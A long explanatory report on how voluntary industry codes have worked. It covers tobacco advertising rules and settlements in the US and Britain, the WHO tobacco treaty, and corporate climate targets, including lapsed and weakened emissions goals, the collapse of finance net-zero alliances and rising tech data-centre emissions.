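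By then the companies had reasons to accept a ban. Since 1967, stations that carried cigarette commercials had also had to broadcast a significant number of anti-smoking messages, and a ban would let the stations drop them. Mother Jones reports that the president of Philip Morris saw another advantage, because new competitors could hardly afford to launch a brand without television. In the bargaining, the industry also got references to cancer removed from the warning label and won a clause that helped it fight smokers' lawsuits for the next 20 years. The head of American Brands, which made Pall Mall and Lucky Strike, told Time that the battle for sales would probably move to other media.

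### A settlement that states could enforce

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which had sought to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 26 years, and more after that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). In return they gained protection from further lawsuits. Each state had its own trial court approve the deal, so a company that broke the terms could be taken to court.

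The settlement's bans on outdoor advertising and cartoon characters such as Joe Camel were easy to check, since anyone could see whether a billboard had come down. The clause on young people was much vaguer. It prohibited "any action, directly or indirectly, to target Youth", meaning people under 18, but set no limits for magazines and created no system for detecting violations.

Charles King and Michael Siegel studied 15 cigarette brands' advertising in 38 magazines between 1995 and 2000. King told a Senate subcommittee that the settlement appeared to have had little effect (*Statement of Charles King III*, 2002). In 1999, the first full year after it, spending on these advertisements rose by 33%. Two years after the settlement, 11 of the 15 brands still reached more than two-thirds of Americans aged 12 to 17. Marlboro, Newport and Camel, the brands teenagers smoked most, reached an average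 of more than 80% of them, or 18.4 million people. Teenagers were counted as reached if they had at least one opportunity to see an advertisement, so fewer will have noticed one.

Hamilton, Turner-Bowker and colleagues (2002), in *Cigarette advertising in magazines*, focused on magazines in which at least 15% of readers were under 18. They compared monthly spending in the 11 months before the settlement, the 19 months after it and the 17 months from July 2000, adjusting for seasonal and long-term trends. After the settlement, spending in these magazines rose sharply even though their share of the companies' magazine budgets fell. This can happen when budgets grow. If a company spends $10 million of a $20 million budget on youth magazines one year and $12 million of a $30 million budget the next, the share drops from 50% to 40%. By reporting only the share, the company could truthfully claim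 progress even though teenagers see more advertising.

Higher advertising prices explain part of the rise in spending. Paul Chung, Craig Garfield and colleagues tracked about 12,000 advertisements, costing $1.01 billion, that the three biggest companies placed in the 36 most widely read magazines from 1997 to 2000. The number of advertisements in youth magazines fell 26% over the period, largely because each one cost more, according to UChicago Medicine's *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement* (2002). Spending figures alone therefore make the companies' conduct look somewhat worse than it was, although the researchers' findings on other magazines count against the companies.

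### Just under the threshold

A ban on targeting young people in magazines needs a definition of a youth magazine. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines, tried to restrict tobacco advertising in the 1990s, it defined one as any magazine with more than 15% of its readers under 18, or more than 2 million readers under 18. *Reducing Tobacco Use* describes how tobacco companies sued to block the FDA's regulations. The settlement did not adopt the FDA's definition, so each company was free to choose its own.

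Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, eventually chose the FDA's limit on young readership for magazines carrying its ads. Reynolds, which made Camel, set its limit at 25% of readers aged 18 or younger. Teenagers from 12 to 17 made up roughly a tenth of Americans aged 12 and over, so a magazine could have twice the average share of teenage readers and still fall within Reynolds's limit. A percentage limit alone also allows ads in the biggest magazines, even when they have many young readers. A magazine with 30 million readers, 2.4 million of them under 18, has only 8% young readers but reaches more teenagers than almost any magazine aimed at them.

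Even the stricter definition left out magazines with youth readership just below its limits. *Glamour* had about 1.9 million readers aged 12 to 17, a little under 15% of its audience, and so passed both of the FDA's tests. Advertising spending in *Glamour* for the three youth brands rose from $1.7 million in 1995 to $4.3 million in 2000, according to Valenti's *Study* (2001), a report for ABC News.

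Chung and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. In the two years after the settlement, companies increased the number of cigarette advertisements in magazines just under the FDA's limits by 14%, while cutting back in official youth magazines and in magazines with few young readers. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson favoured magazines with just under 2 million young readers, and Philip Morris favoured those where just under 15% of readers were young.

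The researchers called this deliberate youth targeting. That is plausible, but magazines popular with 17-year-olds are often popular with 22-year-olds too, so a company trying to reach young adults while avoiding an official blacklist might advertise in much the same magazines. The placement data cannot show what the companies intended, but teenagers who read *Glamour* were exposed to the ads either way.

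The companies maintained that they were complying. A Reynolds spokeswoman told Valenti that the company's policy "fulfills the intent and the spirit" of the settlement. Lorillard's spokesman asked for a uniform readership standard that every company could follow. That request conveniently put off any change, but it had some logic, because a company could lose out by leaving popular magazines on its own.

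### Publicity, then a lawsuit

In May 2000, widely publicised figures showed that cigarette advertising had increased in magazines with many young readers. The next month, Philip Morris announced that it would voluntarily stop advertising in magazines that met the FDA's definition of a youth magazine, and it withdrew from 50 of them. Hamilton and colleagues found that the industry then sharply cut both its spending in youth magazines and their share of its advertising budget, although not every company joined in.

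They credit public pressure. The settlement probably deserves some credit too, because bad publicity does more harm to a company when a state can use the same facts in court. The *Los Angeles Times*, in a report that King cites, described Philip Morris as hoping to defuse an investigation into whether it was obeying the settlement's terms.

King estimated that even if Philip Morris had stayed out of youth magazines for the whole of 2000, Marlboro's advertisements in other magazines would still have reached more than 57% of teenagers, or 13.1 million. Magazines accounted for only 4.6% of the $8.2 billion that the industry spent on marketing in 1999. The rest went on things like coupons, shop displays and payments to retailers, most of which nobody outside the companies monitored.

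Reynolds had not substantially changed its advertising in youth magazines by the end of 2000. California sued it for breaking the settlement, and the trial began in April 2002. That June the judge ruled that Reynolds had indirectly targeted young people and fined it $20 million. In 2004 an appeals court upheld the ruling but ordered the trial court to reconsider the size of the fine. Reynolds settled that December for about $17 million.

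That was about 170 times the most that Meyner could have charged for a single violation, before allowing for inflation. It was also less than 5% of what the industry spent on magazine advertising in 1999, and it came years after the advertisements had run. Unlike California, Meyner could stop advertisements before they ran, but he had this power only as long as the companies wanted him there, whereas Reynolds could not withdraw from California's jurisdiction.

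The companies later used the settlement much as they had used the 1964 code. When the federal government sued them for racketeering, they cited in their defence the restrictions they had agreed with the states and other voluntary changes, which they called irrevocable. Judge Gladys Kessler rejected that defence in 2006 and ruled that the companies had sold their product "with zeal, with deception" and with no regard for the human cost (CNNMoney, 2006).

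## Agreements with governments and a global code: tobacco in Britain and abroad

British tobacco companies negotiated their rules with the government, whereas American cigarette makers wrote their 1964 code themselves. The British government banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965 and from 1971 relied on voluntary agreements to restrict most other cigarette advertising.

### What the companies agreed to

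The first agreement put a health warning on cigarette packets. According to Cairney, Studlar and Mamudu (2012) in *Global Tobacco Control*, companies then agreed in 1977 to stop advertising high-tar cigarettes, in 1980 to spend less on advertising, and in 1986 to stop advertising in cinemas and young women's magazines.

Critics thought the companies had given up little. High-tar brands were already losing market share when their advertising stopped, and a limit on spending suited the firms with the largest sales because smaller rivals could not outspend them. Cairney and colleagues also give a more favourable interpretation, in which the agreements were statements of intent that the government would follow with stronger measures if the results were disappointing, although it took 31 years to introduce them.

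At least one agreement replaced a planned law. In the mid-1970s the health minister, David Owen, wanted to legislate on tobacco and freeze the industry's spending on sports sponsorship. *Bringing you the best*, a history of cigarette sponsorship in cricket, describes how the industry's representative, Tony Garrett, and the sports minister, Denis Howell, worked on an early draft of a voluntary code over informal lunches. Both wanted the spending limit to rise with inflation. Owen changed posts in 1976, the legislation lapsed, and Howell finished the agreement without close supervision from the health department.

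The last agreement was the strictest. Companies promised to remove all permanent shopfront advertising by the end of 1996, to stop advertising on buses and taxis, and to keep posters at least 200 metres from school entrances. They also accepted a 40% cut in the spending limit for cigarette posters. Tom Sackville, a junior health minister, announced these terms in May 1994, while MPs were debating a bill to ban tobacco advertising altogether. Parliament's official record quotes the bill's sponsor, Kevin Barron, as saying this was the 11th time the agreement had been renegotiated (Hansard, 1994).

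### The government's defence

Sackville told MPs that it was wrong to ban advertising for a legal product and that nobody had absolute proof of how advertising affected smoking. He said the number of smokers had fallen steadily under the agreements. He also argued that companies go to great lengths to get round the letter of a law, whereas an agreement could hold them to its spirit. If a company stretched the meaning of "promotional material", for example, it would "know the consequences".

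This last argument has some merit. American companies later moved advertisements into magazines that fell just short of the official definition of a youth magazine, the kind of behaviour Sackville had in mind. But companies will keep to the spirit of an agreement only if they fear the consequences of ignoring it, and in the same debate Sackville said that the government had no wish to ban tobacco advertising. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company facing that government would put the chance of a law close to zero. The companies may have made concessions in 1994 because of Barron's bill, or because they expected a different government before long.

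The fall in smoking is weak evidence that the agreements worked. Liam Fox, the Conservative health spokesman, told MPs in 2001 that tobacco consumption had dropped by more than 37% between 1971 and 1996. The health secretary, Alan Milburn, replied that it had been falling in other developed countries too. Britain had also raised tobacco taxes repeatedly. Fox's figures on advertising are more useful, and show that spending on cigarette advertising in the main media fell by 46% between 1994 and 1998 (Hansard, 2001). The last agreement therefore probably did reduce advertising, though companies could move some of the money into other kinds of promotion.

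### A committee that waited for complaints

The Committee for Monitoring Agreements on Tobacco Advertising and Sponsorship had an independent chairman and equal numbers of members from government departments and the tobacco industry. The public could report advertisements to it. If it found a breach, the company took "immediate remedial action", according to Sackville (Hansard, 1995), who did not mention a fine.

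The number of complaints depends on how many people are looking for breaches. The committee's fifth annual report recorded 31 breaches, and one doctor, working alone or on behalf of organisations, had reported 28 of them, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1992).

In October 1993 health and trading standards staff visited all 84 newsagents in Solihull, a borough next to Birmingham, and found tobacco advertisements on the outside of 70. They reported 28 suspected breaches to the committee, as Robertson, Field and colleagues (1995) describe in *Voluntary agreement on tobacco advertising*. The committee confirmed that ten advertisements, all from Imperial Tobacco, broke the agreement because they carried no health warning. Seven more had no warning but dated from before 1983, so the committee did not count them as breaches as long as the companies corrected them. On another five,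 something covered the warning. The committee called these breaches "inadvertent", meaning that the tobacco company was not responsible.

That year's annual report listed 11 acknowledged breaches nationwide, and ten of them came from Solihull. The borough had about 200,000 of Britain's roughly 57 million people. If breaches were as common elsewhere, the national total would have been almost 3,000. The estimate is crude because a single careless Imperial distributor could account for all ten, but the official figure of 11 was clearly far too low. Sackville nevertheless told Parliament in July 1995 that the committee's next report showed that the industry "has continued to honour its commitments", according to Hansard.

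The 1994 agreement provided more money for monitoring, and in 1995–96 the committee hired independent consultants. They checked whether companies were removing permanent shopfront advertising, keeping posters 200 metres from schools and following the rules on free samples. Hansard (1997) reports "a high level of compliance" on all three, without giving percentages. In the same year the public complained about 119 items, and the committee found 15 breaches.

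Julian Palmer, who worked at a school in west London, complained to the committee 12 times under the poster rule about nearby hoardings, one of them directly opposite the school entrance. Tes' *Cigarette hoardings ban 'not working'* reports that the committee always responded quickly and had the advertisements papered over, but that some reappeared in the same place weeks later. In several cases the poster distributor had told the cigarette company that the site was more than 200 metres from a school. The industry's trade association said companies could not practically check thousands of sites themselves.

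The consultants and Palmer could both be right. If 98% of 10,000 poster sites complied, 200 would still break the rule. The Solihull survey also took place before the 1994 agreement and tested a different rule. So the agreements may well have worked better once someone independent started checking, at least for rules that an inspector could check by measuring.

### What the advertising agencies wrote

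Rules on the content of advertisements were harder to check. In 1999 Parliament's Health Committee used its legal powers to obtain 16 boxes of papers from five agencies that worked for tobacco companies. Hastings and MacFadyen analysed the papers in *A day in the life of an advertising man* (2000) and concluded that the advertising was meant to increase smoking as well as win customers from other brands. They thought that voluntary agreements "simply do not work" and that laws should replace them.

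*Tobacco Marketing and Young People* (Devlin, Eadie and Angus, 2003) quotes the papers at length. One brief for Benson & Hedges had a stated audience of people aged 20 to 25 and asked for models "as young as we can push them with the ASA", the Advertising Standards Authority, which vetted cigarette advertisements. When the authority rejected another idea because it would appeal to children, an agency employee offered to "have a go at fighting this one". A 1999 presentation described Lucky Strike's promotional postcards as "pushing limits of voluntary code".

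Devlin and colleagues chose these quotations from 155 documents that mentioned young people, so they don't show how often agencies behaved like this. The quotations also show the authority rejecting advertisements, as Meyner had done in the United States. But the agencies evidently treated the rules as limits to test, which undermines Sackville's claim that companies would keep to the spirit of an agreement.

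### Why a law replaced the agreements

The health department had evidence for a ban on tobacco advertising well before it asked for one. In 1992 its chief economic adviser, Clive Smee, studied Norway, Finland, Canada and New Zealand, where smoking had fallen by 4% to 9% after advertising bans. He concluded that other factors could not reasonably explain falls of that size. The Conservative government published the research but kept the voluntary agreements.

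Labour won the 1997 election with a promise to ban tobacco advertising, but took five years to do so. It first tried to use a European directive, which the European Court of Justice annulled in 2000 because it rested on the wrong part of the EU treaties. A government bill then ran out of time when the 2001 election was called. A Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, reintroduced the same text, the government adopted it, and it became law in November 2002.

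The Department of Health's *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) explain that the ban was so broad because other countries had found that a partial ban left companies plenty of room to promote tobacco in other ways. The department expected the Act to reduce consumption by 2.5% in the longer term and save about 3,000 lives a year. Smee's figures would have supported a less cautious forecast.

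The Act also dealt with two weaknesses of the agreements. It covered any advertisement whose purpose or effect was to promote tobacco, so prosecutors did not have to prove what a company had intended. Everyone who commissioned, designed, printed, distributed or sold an advertisement could also be liable, although people who had no reason to suspect a problem had a defence. Under the agreement, a tobacco company had blamed a cigarette advertisement opposite a school on a mistake by its poster distributor. A distributor that did this could now be prosecuted.

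### A code for the whole world

While Britain was moving towards a ban, the World Health Organization was negotiating a treaty that could spread such bans to most other countries. In internal papers, tobacco companies described the treaty as an "unprecedented challenge" to their freedom to do business, according to *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*. Between 1999 and 2001, British American Tobacco (BAT), Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco worked on an alternative called Project Cerberus.

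In September 2001 tobacco companies announced the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards, which they planned to introduce by the end of 2002. Under the standards, advertisements would not suggest that smoking made people athletic or sexually successful. Companies would advertise only in publications with at least 75% adult readers and would keep billboards at least 100 metres from schools. The companies asked governments, UN agencies and the World Bank to support the standards.

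Many of these rules were weaker than ones the companies already followed. Britain's last agreement had kept posters 200 metres from schools. Philip Morris had already accepted a 15% limit on the share of young readers in American magazines where it advertised, but the new standards allowed up to 25%. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Joins World Health Organization in Exposing Tobacco Industry's 'International Marketing Standards'* (2001) noted that the standards also omitted discounts, shop displays and payments to retailers, which were among the industry's largest marketing expenses. In countries with no rules, the standards could still have been an improvement.

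Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008) found in *Project Cerberus* that the companies had originally planned for an independent body to audit compliance. The version they announced had no such body. Independent auditing was the one feature that would have set the standards apart from most earlier tobacco codes, and without it governments had only the companies' own account of how well the rules were working.

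The standards persuaded few of their intended supporters. In Marketing Week's *Government rebuffs tobacco ad standards*, a British health department spokesman said the government was unlikely to agree to standards when it had promised a ban. WHO's *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001) listed seven countries, including Canada, Australia and Thailand, that had already replaced voluntary agreements with laws. It also quoted analysts at the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston, who thought the companies could be trying to counter the WHO's proposals.

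The companies had used codes this way before. In 1995 an industry official in the Middle East proposed a voluntary code that companies could show governments as a "demonstration of responsibility". When Lebanon's health ministry discussed an advertising ban in 2000, industry planners listed practices they could give up, hoping to settle the matter "for many years to come". *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes both documents.

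### The treaty's advertising article

The World Health Assembly unanimously adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and the convention had 168 signatories when it closed for signature, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Article 13 of the convention requires governments to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of joining, unless their constitutions prevent it.

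| | Britain's 1994 agreement | The 2001 standards | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that agreed | Companies that agreed | Governments that joined the treaty |
| Posters near schools | None within 200 metres | None within 100 metres | No posters anywhere |
| Magazines | None aimed mainly at under-18s | At least 75% adult readers | No advertisements |
| Who checks | A committee, half of it from the industry | No independent body | Each government, under its own law |

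The treaty has no effect on companies until governments pass laws. By 2014 the least developed countries had written only 45% of the treaty's recommended policies into law, compared with 70% in rich countries, according to *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*. Where a government has not passed these laws, a company's own code may still be the main restriction on its advertising.

### Codes for newer nicotine products

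Some tobacco laws also leave out e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, which contain no tobacco leaf. Tobacco companies' share of e-cigarette sales grew from 20% in 2014 to 44% in 2019, according to *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation*, which also describes the industry's resistance to tighter rules.

BAT's *International Marketing Principles* now cover all its products, a wider range than the 2001 standards covered. The company promises to apply them in every market, even where they are stricter than local law, and states that young people should never use tobacco or nicotine. But BAT's description of its own rules is not evidence that it follows them. Outside assessments also need scrutiny, including the Tobacco Transformation Index, which rates how far tobacco companies are changing. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's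 Tobacco Transformation Index* points out that the index was funded and overseen by a foundation that got all its money from the industry.

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) argues that governments should be wary of such partnerships. It cites a 1989 planning document prepared for a major British-based tobacco company as evidence that the industry knew its voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to prevent regulation and gain access to governments.

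In the United States, the dispute is now about how strictly the government enforces existing law. In July 2026 public health groups, paediatricians and parents sued the FDA over a policy that allows companies to market e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches it has not authorised, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. If the policy survives, how those products are marketed will depend more on their makers' voluntary promises.

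## Corporate emissions targets: met, missed, lapsed and withdrawn

Tobacco companies could argue for years about whether an advertisement targeted the young. Most corporate climate targets contain a number and a year, so it should be easier to tell whether a company has met one. But companies often change the number or the year, or stop mentioning the target, before it falls due.

### What a target covers

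Companies divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, scope 2 comes from generating the electricity it buys, and scope 3 is everything else along its supply chain and in the use of its products. A brewery's boilers produce scope 1 emissions, while growing its barley, making its bottles and chilling its beer in shops fall under scope 3. Scope 3 is often the largest and the hardest to measure or control. An oil company's scope 3 emissions include those from burning the fuel it sells, so a target limited to scopes 1 and 2 leaves out most of the warming its products cause.

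An absolute target limits a company's total emissions. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output or sales, so a growing company can meet it while its total emissions rise. The aluminium company Péchiney accepted an intensity target. The 2020 target that Finnair let lapse was also an intensity target, a cut of about 17% from 2013 levels, according to Columbia News Service.

Absolute targets have become more common. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of targets at nearly 3,000 companies listed in the United States. Roughly half of the targets in 2010 were intensity targets, but by 2024 more than three-quarters were absolute, excluding net-zero goals.

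A base year with unusually high emissions also makes a target easier to meet. Aldy and colleagues suggest that a company might choose a large percentage cut from a high baseline to please both environmentalists, who notice the percentage, and investors worried about costs, who notice the baseline.

### How companies set, validate and report targets

A company chooses the scopes, base year, deadline and percentage cut for its own emissions target. It can then ask the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit, to check whether the target matches a path for its industry that fits the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. The SBTi's approval shows that a target is ambitious enough, but is little evidence of whether the company will meet it. Meta, which owns Facebook, is far behind on its approved target to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% by 2030,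 according to *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026).

SBTi's *Target dashboard* lists companies with targets alongside those that have only committed to developing one. In March 2024 the SBTi marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, as removed because they had not submitted a target for approval within two years, as promised. The missed deadline was for submitting a target rather than cutting emissions, and several of the companies kept shorter-term targets that the SBTi had approved. Outside bodies rarely recorded publicly, company by company, that a climate promise had expired.

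Companies report progress in their own sustainability reports or to CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which surveys them about emissions. CDP does not survey every company, and some of those it surveys do not respond or keep their answers private. When Aldy and colleagues compared CDP's data for 2023 with companies' own documents, 58% of the firms with targets appeared only in the documents.

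The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but immediately put it on hold because of legal challenges. In May 2026, the commission signalled that it would rescind the rule. Listed American companies therefore still have no standard national requirement to report their targets or emissions.

### The targets that fell due in 2020

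*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) is the published version of the study that could find no outcome for 31% of firms. It used CDP data to follow 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Together, these companies directly emitted about 5% of the world's greenhouse gases. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. On average, the targets called for a cut of about 24%.

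A target counted as achieved if the company reported reaching it, and as failed if the company's final report showed it had fallen short. A target lapsed if the company kept answering CDP's survey but stopped reporting on the target before its final year without having reached it.

| Group | Achieved | Failed | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,041 firms | 633 (61%) | 88 (8%) | 320 (31%) |
| 750 firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure | 425 (57%) | 69 (9%) | 256 (34%) |
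| 291 firms in other countries | 208 (71%) | 19 (7%) | 64 (22%) |

The count of lapsed targets is probably too low. The researchers counted a company as a success if it met one target and let another lapse, and they left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. The successes are self-reported, although firms that reported success had cut their emissions more than firms that reported failure.

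For 117 companies whose absolute targets had lapsed, the researchers compared actual emissions in 2020 with the promised level and found that 63% would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 lapsed firms, about 200 more companies would have failed, and the failure rate for the whole sample would be 28% instead of 8%. That estimate is rough, because the other lapsed firms had intensity targets, which a growing company can find easier to meet.

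More than a third of the 117 were on course to succeed. Some companies seem to have replaced a 2020 target with a tougher one for a later year, while others quietly dropped a target they expected to miss. As a group, firms whose targets lapsed cut their emissions about as much as those that met theirs, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the lapses, since only 15% of these firms stopped reporting in 2020.

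Only two oil, gas or coal companies reported missing a target, but about 39% of the sector let one lapse, the highest share of any industry. Counting only reported failures would make energy look like one of the most reliable sectors.

The 633 successes also don't show how much the targets achieved. A company's emissions can fall because it sells a factory or because its local grid gets cleaner. Government policy can also reduce them, as Aldy and colleagues explain. Suppose a company would spend up to $30 a tonne on cuts for the sake of its reputation, and the government charges it $50 for every tonne it emits. The company will make every cut that costs less than $50 whether or not it has a target, so the target adds nothing. Some companies set the carbon price they use in their own planning to match a tax or permit price they already face.

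### Little penalty for missing, some reward for announcing

Jiang and colleagues looked for signs that companies were penalized for missing their targets. They found no significant difference in share prices between firms that missed their targets and firms that met them around the dates when the results came out. The firms that missed did not receive more environmental proposals from shareholders, more negative news coverage or lower environmental ratings either. With only 88 failures, the study could have overlooked a small penalty, but it probably would have detected a large one.

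The researchers also tested whether investors had reacted earlier, when companies first fell behind, or had excused firms that set ambitious targets or were hit hard by the pandemic. None of these explained the lack of a penalty. The only penalty they found was a lower environmental score from MSCI, which rates companies for investors, for firms that missed easy targets.

The missed targets received little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. Twelve companies issued press releases about their 2020 results, all announcing success. News outlets covered the results of 48 firms that met their targets and only three that missed them.

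The three failures that made the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and each company had admitted the failure in its own report. Headlines named the missed target at Kraft Heinz and FedEx. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's 4.2% relative to their expected performance. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. The two share price falls are weak evidence that publicity hurts companies, since other news could have caused them. If it does, the harm falls on companies that admit failing rather than those that say nothing. FedEx's disclosure was useful to others because it drew attention to a shortage of low-carbon aviation fuel.

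Companies were rewarded more for announcing a target than for meeting it. After they announced their 2020 targets, their environmental ratings and long-term media coverage improved significantly, although their share prices did not. News outlets covered the announcements of 89 firms and the results of 51. If a company gains goodwill by making a promise and doesn't lose it by breaking the promise, it has no reason to spend money on keeping its word unless it has some other incentive.

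Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records. This fits the idea that companies had come to see targets as an easy way to get good publicity, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the cleanest companies set targets first.

### More lapses where the rules were stricter

Companies let targets lapse more often in countries that required environmental disclosure and in countries with a carbon price, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

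Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies in stricter countries may face more pressure to succeed, so that dropping a target early harms them less than visibly missing it, much as some firms leave the stock market to escape financial regulation. Alternatively, companies in less strict countries may be claiming successes that would prove false if checked, in which case the 71% success rate there is too high. The study's evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, but recalculating the reported successes from emissions data in both groups of countries would help.

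Companies in the European Union let 35% of targets lapse, compared with 22% in the United States, but the two also differ in their legal systems, industries and reporting habits. A company could comply with a general duty to publish environmental information without saying what became of an old target. Lapses were less common in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions got more news coverage. This suggests that it matters whether anyone reads the disclosures, though well-known companies may also have more money to spend on cutting emissions.

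### Changing a target before it falls due

In Aldy and colleagues' database, 83% of the firms with targets had revised at least one before its target year. About 42% of revisions made the target less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious and 44% left the level unchanged. These figures compare the size of the promised cut, so a delayed target can count as unchanged. In 2025, PepsiCo moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, which keeps the level at zero but allows ten more years of emissions.

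The number of companies in the database with a target fell from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024, according to *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026). *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (Net Zero Tracker, 2026) found that more of the world's 50 largest listed companies were weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them. Most of the retreats had come since 2024, especially in finance and in oil and gas.

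Shell gave up an emissions target for 2035 and weakened another for 2030 (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*). The meat company JBS withdrew its net-zero pledge, according to Best (2026, *JBS scraps net-zero target in review of emissions goals*).

| Company | Earlier target | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, from 2016 levels | 15% to 20% by 2030, and none for 2035 |
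| BP | In 2020, cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030, from 2019 levels | 25% in 2023, then in 2025 a plan to raise production |
| PepsiCo | Net zero by 2040 | Net zero by 2050 |
| JBS | Net zero by 2040 | None |

Shell's targets covered the use of its products, but because they were intensity targets, the company could meet them by selling more low-carbon energy without selling less oil. BP's original target was harder to meet because it required the company to produce less oil and gas, which would also have reduced its revenue every year. BP weakened the target and then withdrew it, all within five years.

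Some companies blame governments. TotalEnergies indicated that it would not pursue a net-zero transition plan because current policies are too weak to meet the Paris goals. The power company Constellation Energy included this excuse in its original pledge, promising carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". Constellation was open about this condition, and such conditions are often realistic, but they make a pledge almost impossible to break.

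### How the finance alliances came apart

Banks emit little themselves, so their climate pledges mostly concern the companies they lend to. A bank that turns away an oil producer may lose the business to a competitor, which gives banks a reason to make such pledges together.

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members committed to reaching net zero by 2050, setting interim targets and reporting transparently, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025).

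Six large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, quit the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between late December 2024 and early January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Canada's six largest banks had followed by the end of January. In April the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets aimed strictly at 1.5°C of warming and allowed them to aim for the Paris Agreement's upper limit of well below 2°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer (ESG Dive, 2025).

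On 27 August 2025 the alliance paused its work and asked its members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN's partnership with the finance industry. The members agreed, and it closed on 3 October. The latest version of its guidance refers to banks in general, so any bank can use it, but no bank has promised to follow it.

Firms that invest other people's money had a similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. When Allianz joined in 2021, it said each member set a target for the share of its assets to manage in line with net zero by 2050, and reviewed the target at least every five years with a view to reaching 100%. The initiative suspended its work in January 2025, soon after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. Outsiders lost the easiest way to compare the firms' pledges, because the initiative also took its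 commitment statement, its list of members and their targets off its website, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

In October 2025 the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative stopped asking members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). It relaunched in February 2026 with more than 250 members and seven required actions instead of ten, according to the initiative (2026). Under its new statement, progress depends on clients, government policy and other companies' actions. Members must still publish a plan for meeting their commitments, and the initiative republished their earlier targets unless they had asked to review them. Few American firms rejoined, and BlackRock stayed out.

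Politics best explains the timing of the American departures. The banks had operated under the alliance's rules for more than three years, then left within weeks of each other, just before a government hostile to climate policy took office. Banks kept leaving after the alliance loosened its rules in April, which suggests that strict rules were not the main problem.

The politicians could apply pressure through competition law. *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (Jessop, 2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust rules. According to SDG News, BlackRock cited legal inquiries from public officials as one of its reasons for leaving the asset managers' group.

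Antitrust can explain only part of what happened, because a bank worried about agreements with its competitors can leave an alliance and keep its own target. HSBC and Barclays said on leaving that they still aimed for net zero by 2050, but Wells Fargo dropped that goal in February 2025, a few weeks after it left. By October 2026 leading banks were scaling back their net-zero commitments and in some cases withdrawing them, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026). For the banks that weakened or dropped their own targets, politics or profit must have mattered as well. Once the big American lenders had left, the remaining members were also competing with rivals that had made no such promise.

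The London asset manager Impax told ESG Dive that it was standing by the targets it submitted in 2022. UBS's bank left the banking alliance, but its asset management arm is the largest member of the relaunched initiative.

### Technology companies and their data centres

Technology companies set some of the most ambitious climate targets of any industry, and for years they looked able to meet them, until they started building AI data centres much faster than planned.

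| Company | Main target | Emissions in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 20 million tonnes, up 25% in a year | Keeps the target |
| Google | Halve emissions from 2019 levels and reach net zero by 2030 | Up 18% in a year and 81% since 2019 | Keeps the target |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | About 81 million tonnes, up 16% in a year and 58% since 2019 | Keeps the target |
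| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | 11.9 million tonnes, up 45% in a year | Reconsidering the date |

Google would have to cut its emissions by 72% in five years to halve them from the 2019 level. Its electricity use grew by 37% in 2025, yet its reported scope 2 emissions fell by 3% as it bought more clean power, according to ESG Dive. The growth in its emissions came mainly from scope 3, which makes up 80% of Google's footprint and includes manufacturing servers and constructing buildings. By Google's own estimate, its emissions would have been five times larger without its efforts to reduce them, so its climate programme may have had a large effect even as the company moved away from its target.

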